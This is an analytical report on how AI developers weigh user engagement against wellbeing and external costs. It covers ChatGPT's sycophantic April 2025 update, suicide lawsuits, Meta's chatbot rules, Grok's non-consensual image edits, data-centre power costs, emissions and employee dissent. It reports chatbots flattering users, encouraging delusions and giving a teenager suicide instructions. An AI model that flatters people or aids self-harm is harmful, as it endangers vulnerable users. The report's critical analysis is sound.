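Developers have usually put usage ahead of wellbeing until complaints, press reports or lawsuits made the harm expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, because trial users liked it, although some of its own testers had doubts. It withdrew the version within days, after the public objected. Character.AI, Meta and xAI also took their strictest measures only after outsiders exposed the harm. Developers introduced a few protections earlier, but these probably cost them little.

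Users choose the product, so harm to them is not strictly an externality, but harm also falls on people who did not choose it, such as the parents of a teenage user who dies or a woman whose photograph a stranger alters with Grok.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, often by being too flattering or agreeable. A chatbot can learn this behavior without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure an answer's quality, and another might measure how much users like it.

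Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the two signals score two possible answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Quality | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, criticism scores 0.9 − 0.4*w* and praise scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Criticism scores higher when *w* is below about 0.43. A developer that raises the weight on approval from 40% to 45% starts training its model to praise bad plans, even though quality still has more weight than approval.

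Developers can also introduce flattery when they choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. If it picks the version that brings the most people back the next day, it may get the most useful one, or the one that praises people most and ends every answer with a question. The company can't tell from return visits alone whether someone came back because they solved a problem or because they are lonely and can't stop.

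### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to the model went wrong. The company had changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

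The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

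OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block future launches, even when A/B tests look good.

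OpenAI admitted its mistake frankly, but withdrawing the update is weak evidence that it would sacrifice usage for wellbeing. Its most vocal users hated the update, so keeping it would have been bad for business too. Subtler flattery might have drawn no complaints. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with praise that users tire of, but it wouldn't help users who enjoy being dependent on the model.

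### What employees said about the decision

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported several things that the company's account had left out or described differently.

Four employees said people in the trial were more likely to return to the new version every day. By then, return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company had written that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team's formal feedback was vaguer than its internal discussion.

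The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering by Altman's account, since it was one of "the last couple of" updates that he said had this fault. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy sooner, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's staff had seen the danger even earlier. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app in which people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model by asking about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave detailed, harmful guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had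 been foreseen.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It was less flattering and challenged delusions more often. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence that wellbeing and usage conflicted, because the executive responsible for usage thought the safer model was hurting it. OpenAI kept GPT-5's protections, but Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and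 that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company wanted to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it tracked return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. People do return to useful products, but the April update showed that they also return for other reasons.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers after they protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, which did not mention safety, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help these customers had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

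That percentage understates demand, because people on the free plan could no longer choose the model. Even 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

Some of them fought the decision. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners called it a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice, and they complained that it had promised plenty. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model.

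Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. According to the Free Press Journal, more than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. People who post about losing a chatbot are not typical users, but their attachment was real. It could show that GPT-4o comforted lonely people, made them dependent, or both. Making the product less addictive would have disappointed these users. OpenAI instead kept selling them the old model for another six months.

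### The suicide lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent suit of this kind in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot had caused his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle her suit and several brought by other families, so no jury decided that question.

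In November 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said fewer than a tenth of its users had reported being under 18. It went bankrupt in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had struggled to earn enough revenue and had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, so the ban may have contributed little to the bankruptcy.

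The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him practical instructions. His parents sued that August, and OpenAI then admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In its reply to the court, OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't excuse the instructions.

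Other claims have followed, and they remain allegations:

- CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.
- Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.
- Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.
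- Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) covers a claim that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself.

Causation is hard to prove. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. But about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A list of cases therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides. It may also have persuaded some people to get help, and those cases rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

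Conversation logs are better evidence about a single case because they show what the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what would have happened without it. Research on groups can leave cause and effect unclear. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more.

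OpenAI also examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out. It estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These people may have been ill before they used the app, but a company that knows so many vulnerable people use its product has reason to make it safer even without proof that it caused their illness. Mental health professionals told the Times that many more people could be at risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

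### Meta's rules for children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the passages allowing this were mistaken and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

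Meta's much larger legal settlement that August concerned features of Instagram and Facebook that allegedly made children use them compulsively (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years if a court approves the deal. The settlement does not mention chatbots, but it could be a model for cases against AI companies. Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026).

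One term of the deal directly addresses the race to the bottom. Meta would limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and to one hour if other social media platforms accept similar terms. As with watermarks, each company loses less by adopting the measure if its rivals do too. Chatbot developers could make a similar conditional promise.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The victims had not consented, and many had never used Grok. Bengio and colleagues used this kind of harm as an example of an externality.

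The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones, so the number of real victims is uncertain.

X first limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but this did not address complaints about images of women or of children in bikinis. Some news outlets quoted apologies that Grok had generated, but a chatbot's output is not an admission by the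 company. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, which are not findings of guilt.

xAI had good reason to expect the problem, because it had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual images and video the previous August. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the company had relaxed its limits on sexual material while trying to make Grok more popular. User approval is an especially bad guide here. Someone who asks for such an image and gets it is satisfied, and the woman in the photograph has no thumbs-down button.

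### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheap Go plan in February 2026, the same week it retired GPT-4o, as ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) noted. Altman had called advertising a "last resort" two years earlier.

Advertising can make long conversations more profitable for an AI developer. When a customer pays a fixed monthly fee, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in no direct revenue, although people who use a service every day are less likely to cancel. With advertising, the extra hour can earn enough to cover its cost. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18 or beside topics such as mental health, and that it did not optimise for time spent in the app. Outsiders can check where the advertisements appear,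 but not what the company optimises for.

Anthropic promised that same month to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that ads would give the company a reason to prolong conversations. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users. Anthropic also publicised the decision in Super Bowl commercials, so the promise helped promote the company. Altman replied that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. That is a real benefit, and Anthropic's choice does little for those people.

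### Which protections came before the pressure?

| Measure | Likely cost | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bars adult content made with its models (2021) | A few customers | Concern among its staff |
| OpenAI withdraws the April 2025 update | Little, because many users disliked it | Public complaints |
| OpenAI makes GPT-5 less flattering (August 2025) | Some usage | Press reports, but not the Raine suit |
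| OpenAI adds parental alerts and age prediction (from September 2025) | Some teenage use, and adults it mistakes for children | The Raine suit |
| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chats (November 2025) | Up to about a tenth of its users | Several lawsuits |
| Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters (January 2026) | Some teenage use | The leaked rules |
| X restricts Grok's editing of real people (January 2026) | Some use and subscriptions | Public anger and investigations |
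| Anthropic refuses advertising (February 2026) | Possible future revenue | No known lawsuit over advertising in Claude |

The order of events doesn't prove why a company acted. Safety changes take months to build, and OpenAI's head of safety systems was presenting work on vulnerable users in June 2025, before the Raines sued. OpenAI had started its study with MIT in 2024, when few people were asking about emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Some of its staff clearly cared about the problem before it led to legal action, though this did not stop the April release.

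Some protections also serve a commercial purpose. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it had introduced age prediction to support a planned version of ChatGPT for adults. The check that keeps minors away from sexual conversations would also let the company sell such conversations to adults.

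## Who pays for the electricity, the pollution and the lost jobs?

The electricity costs, pollution and job losses fall mostly on people outside the companies. In 2026 the largest AI developers promised to pay the electricity costs their data centres create, but other customers are still paying billions of dollars of those costs. Google and Microsoft still have ambitious climate goals for 2030, but their emissions have grown by more than half. xAI ran dozens of gas turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi without air permits, and developers have spent little on workers who may lose their jobs to AI. Some of these effects are easier to count than the harms from misuse or bad advice.

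### How a data centre raises other people's bills

A large data centre often needs new power lines and substations. Utilities usually charge all their customers for this equipment, so households pay part of the cost. Customers in seven states are paying $4.4 billion for transmission upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania.

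Data centres also push up the market price of power. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, holds auctions for capacity, in which power plants promise to be available when needed. Suppose its customers need 100 units and pay $10 for each. A data centre adds 5 units of demand, and the price rises to $15. The data centre pays the full $75 for its 5 units, but the other customers now pay $1,500 instead of $1,000. The extra $500, a pecuniary externality, goes to power plant owners.

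The trade publication Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the capacity charges in the last four main auctions to data centres. PJM normally buys capacity about three years ahead, so customers also pay for capacity for data centres that may never open. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive.

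New demand can also lower bills, because a big new customer can cover part of a grid's large fixed costs. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but that some utilities combine new costs with old, lower sales figures to lock in higher rates. Who gains therefore depends heavily on how regulators set rates.

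### The promises to pay

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) promised in January that the company would pay its own way. OpenAI followed a week later with *Stargate Community* (2026), named after its data centre programme, and Anthropic made its own promise in February. On 4 March, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

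| Promise | Central wording | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "We'll pay our way to ensure our datacenters don't increase your electricity prices" | Covers data centres that Microsoft builds, owns and operates |
| OpenAI | It will pay its own way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices" | Terms vary by site, and partners do much of the paying |
| Anthropic | It "will cover electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers" | For computing power it leases from existing data centres, it is only "exploring" what to do |
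| White House pledge | "paying the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, no matter what" | No penalty for breaking it |

Anthropic has made the most complete promise on paper. It offers to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Where it has not brought enough new power online, it also offers to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices. In the example above, it would owe the other customers $500 on top of its own $75. But Anthropic has long rented computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google, so the exception for leased capacity could be large. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page does not list Anthropic as a signatory, although Anthropic's own promise goes further than the pledge on prices.

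The market monitor, Joseph Bowring, says companies cannot keep the White House pledge in PJM under its current rules, because everyone buys in the same auction. He wants a separate auction for data centres that do not arrange their own supply. In August PJM instead proposed that, from June 2027, it would stop buying capacity in the main auction for large new customers without their own capacity, and would cut their power when the grid is under strain. The plan needed federal approval and considerable help from the states (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*).

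### Who makes them pay?

State regulators set most of the rates that determine who pays. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that states must now write the companies' pledge into binding rules. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from four of the companies that signed it.) Virginia, for example, makes large users pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contract for and 60% of the generation, even if they never use it. That protects other customers if a data centre closes early, though not completely.

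In July, 23 governors joined the White House pledge, but they promised only to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible". In September, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the shifting of data center costs to ratepayers. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) expected the bill mainly to reinforce what states were already doing, and thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections.

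Wisconsin has tested the promises most directly. Microsoft and OpenAI both cited a proposed electricity rate there as an example of how they would protect other customers. But under the proposal, data centres could either pay the whole cost of new power plants or pay 75% of the construction cost and leave other customers with the remaining 25% and all the fuel costs, according to WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*. The utility had negotiated much of the proposal with Microsoft and the data centre developer Vantage, according to the Vernon Reporter, though that does not show which of them wanted the cheaper option.

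The state's regulator removed that option in April. It also lengthened the minimum contract from 10 years to 15 and lowered the rate's demand threshold for data centres from 500 megawatts to 100, according to WisBusiness and the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026). Microsoft welcomed the stricter version. Other people will still pay some of the costs, because federal law prevents the utility from charging a data centre for transmission until it starts drawing power, and customers of neighbouring utilities share the cost of the lines.

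Microsoft was less accommodating in Illinois, where the utility ComEd wanted large new customers to guarantee certain payments. Jacobs (2026), in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, says Microsoft argued that regulators should not require it to sign binding commitments to pay for the costs it causes. In the part of the filing quoted by the federal energy commissioner Judy Chang, Microsoft objects only to basing minimum payments on the revenue ComEd expected. A company can fairly dispute a formula, but opposing binding terms is hard to reconcile with a promise to pay its way.

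There is still little public evidence of actual payments. Anthropic's announcement gives no amounts, and OpenAI's examples are mostly plans and proposed rates. The contracts in Wisconsin are better evidence because a regulator can enforce them, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether the protection works until they see future bills.

The companies had good business reasons to make these promises. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Klaus and MacCarthy, and Microsoft itself called it both unfair and "politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay. Electricity is also a modest part of the cost of an AI data centre, far less than the chips, so a company may be willing to pay extra for power to open a year sooner.

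### Climate goals and rising emissions

Google and Microsoft set their main climate goals before the AI boom. Neither has dropped its 2030 goal, but both are getting further from meeting it.

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2030 | Net-zero emissions, including a cut of half from the base year | Remove more carbon than it emits |
| Base year | 2019 | 2020 |
| Latest annual change | Up 18% (2025) | Up 25% (year to June 2025) |
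| Change since base year | Up 81% | Up about 58% |

Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025. Its emissions rose largely because of the manufacture of AI hardware, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google aims to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, which would now require cutting emissions by about 72% in five years. Trellis reports that Google calls the target "intentionally aspirational". In 2023, Google stopped claiming that its operations were carbon neutral.

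Google has still spent heavily on clean power. It signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, and its operational emissions fell even as it used more electricity, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. ESG Dive reported Google's estimate that its total emissions would have been five times as large without its efforts, a figure that depends on the company's own model of what it would otherwise have done. The online highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) include 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions but omit its actual emissions.

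Microsoft's emissions rose from 16.2 million to 20.3 million tonnes in a year, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. Part of the increase comes from more honest accounting. Microsoft used to buy certificates from existing wind and solar farms, which let it count their electricity as its own even though the farms would have run anyway. It paused these purchases to concentrate on new clean power. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* shows emissions from purchased energy growing from nearly 2% of the total to 13%. That is about 2.3 million tonnes more, so the pause could explain at most a little over half of the 4.1 million tonne increase.

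Microsoft tells communities near its data centres that it is "on path" to becoming carbon negative, but its carbon removal contracts make this hard to believe. The projects it added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, slightly more than it now emits in two years. To meet the goal without cutting emissions, it would need to remove more than 20 million tonnes in 2030 alone.

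Microsoft has done better on water. In the same year, it for the first time replenished more water worldwide than it withdrew, five years before its deadline. But water restored in one region does not help a town in another, and Microsoft now promises to replenish water in the districts where it uses it.

### xAI's turbines

A developer can keep its promise about electricity bills by generating its own power, but its neighbours then have to live with the exhaust. xAI began generating its own power in 2024, when it opened its Colossus data centre in south Memphis before the grid could fully supply it. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, photographed 35 gas turbines from the air, and thermal images showed 33 of them running. xAI had no air permit for any of them. The company and local officials relied on an exemption for temporary equipment.

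The law centre estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls and limited their emissions of these gases to 87 tons a year. That is about 6 tons per turbine, compared with 34 to 57 in the law centre's estimate. The turbines may have emitted less than they could have, but the difference suggests that controls would have prevented most of the pollution.

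Air measurements are less clear. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Using satellite data, University of Tennessee researchers found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79%, though peaks vary more than averages. Neither result shows how many people became ill.

xAI said its turbines complied with the law and that its permanent equipment would be among the cleanest of its kind. It then took a similar course across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it had 27 turbines running without permits by early 2026. Mississippi's regulator treated them as temporary and therefore exempt, although the US Environmental Protection Agency had rejected that reading of federal law in January. In March the state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, and in April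 the civil rights group NAACP sued over the 27.

xAI also signed the White House pledge that March. The pledge asks companies to "build, bring, or buy" their own power but sets no limit on pollution, so gas turbines beside a residential area can count towards keeping it.

### What developers have done about lost jobs

Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Critics object that such warnings also advertise AI, since employers who hear that it can replace junior staff have a reason to buy it. But some of Anthropic's research is poor advertising. In March 2026 its economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, though they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

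Independent studies have also found mixed results. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that, among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the whole labour market that year, and a large Danish study found almost no effect on pay or hours. These findings can all be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small share of all workers. Overhiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates may also explain part of the decline among young workers. Models have improved a great deal since the period these studies cover, so the results are of little use for predicting what will happen next.

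Developers have mostly responded with data, grants and training. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published figures on the tasks people give Claude. It also offered researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000. OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. Such data are useful to governments and cost little to produce. Even the larger programmes are small compared with the companies' revenue.

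| Programme | Amount | Approximate share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Elevate (2025) | $4 billion over five years, partly in technology | 0.3% each year |
| Google's AI Opportunity Fund (2024) | $75 million | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund (2025) | $50 million | 0.4% |

The Microsoft, Google and OpenAI programmes don't pay people who lose their jobs. Microsoft and Google mainly teach people to use AI, which also creates customers for it, and OpenAI's fund supports nonprofits with a range of aims. Microsoft announced its programme a week after saying it would cut about 9,000 of its jobs. The closest thing to a test of direct support began before ChatGPT existed. It was a study of cash payments, partly funded by Altman and OpenAI, that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years.

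Amodei has suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue for the government to redistribute. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, so it would have owed about $420 million a year. Anthropic could pay that much voluntarily, but a tax would make its rivals pay too.

Data centres do create some work. Microsoft says more than 1,300 skilled tradespeople are building its data centres in Washington state, and that it will have more than 650 employees and contractors running them by the end of 2027. But these jobs don't help people who have lost work elsewhere, such as illustrators.

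### Why companies accept some costs and resist others

Whether an AI developer acts on a harm seems to depend little on how easily the harm can be measured. Google and Microsoft count their carbon emissions in detail but have let those emissions grow. Anthropic offered to pay for its effect on electricity prices, even though experts can only estimate that effect.

Local opposition explains more. A town can refuse a data centre because of its effect on bills, but the people harmed by climate change and those who may lose their jobs live all over the world and have no such power. Opposition also needs an official willing to act on it. Residents objected in both Wisconsin and Memphis, but Wisconsin's regulator tightened the terms before approving them, while officials in Memphis let xAI run its turbines for about a year before requiring a permit.

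Paying for electricity may not gain the companies much local support. In a Gallup poll cited by Klaus and MacCarthy, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres. Only 15% of opponents gave energy costs as a reason, while half mentioned the effect on resources.

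## What can employees change from inside?

Employees have been more successful at changing how AI companies treat their staff than at changing what the companies build. They have done best when many were ready to leave at once, or when they exposed something the company could not defend. People who objected alone have usually failed to persuade the company, and some have been forced out of their jobs.

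Unlike outside critics, employees can see what a company is doing, and the company can't train models without them. OpenAI's staff used that dependence in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back, although they were opposing the board that was supposed to protect the company's mission.

### Objecting and refusing

An employee risks little by telling a manager about a problem, but the manager can easily ignore it. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, but the company released it anyway in April 2025.

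Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, lost her job after a dispute of this kind. In 2020 she co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy they use, the prejudices they pick up from web text and how their fluent text can mislead people. Many of these harms fall on people outside the company. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

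Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and why they objected. She said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation and, citing the email, ended her employment immediately instead of negotiating a leaving date. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

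Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive apologised for how the episode had made some staff feel, and the company changed its procedures for sensitive departures. But in February 2021 it also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the next month, and Google continued to develop language models. The dispute may have made Google more cautious about releasing LaMDA, but there is no public evidence that it did.

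Two studies from 2023 suggest that Gebru's experience was an extreme case of a common problem. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention because product teams cared most about launch dates. Their companies rewarded quantifiable results, but ethical improvements often can't be quantified. Frequent reorganisations also separated them from colleagues who had learned to trust them. They lacked formal authority, so they had to rely on persistence and goodwill. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

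For *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers came from five continents, and many worked outside the big technology companies. They named their own concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to military work and whether their industry should exist. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to fix it, and some could not risk losing their jobs. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power to resolve ethical problems, not only training to spot them.

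Neither study shows how often objections succeed, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part. Leading AI researchers also have more bargaining power than most of these engineers, since a rival would hire them quickly.

Refusing to do the work can be more effective if the company has few people who can do it. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate computers. Google needed the feature to win secret military work. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed it or reduced its scope, and Google is not known to have punished the engineers. But the company later built and sold such a system, so the refusal only delayed it.

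### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, which suggests that his concern was sincere.

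In May the news site Vox revealed the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it would not use that power, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

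This was a quick and nearly complete success, partly because dropping the threat didn't delay any products or cost OpenAI any revenue. Current employees also had a selfish reason to object, since they would have faced the same threat when they left.

Jan Leike resigned that month over what OpenAI was building, and the effect of his resignation is less clear. He had co-led a safety team that OpenAI had promised computing power. He wrote that the team had struggled to get it and that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security, which can now stop the release of a model. OpenAI may already have planned the committee, because it was starting to train a new model. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, so he probably lost less by protesting than Kokotajlo expected to lose.

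In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
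- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement agreements, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. No leading developer is known to have accepted the request about confidential information. That request would have required companies to give up the most control, because employees could have decided when the public needed to know a secret.

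### A letter that the bosses signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, attracted about a hundred times as many signatures. It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Its one request was for the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing such development if necessary.

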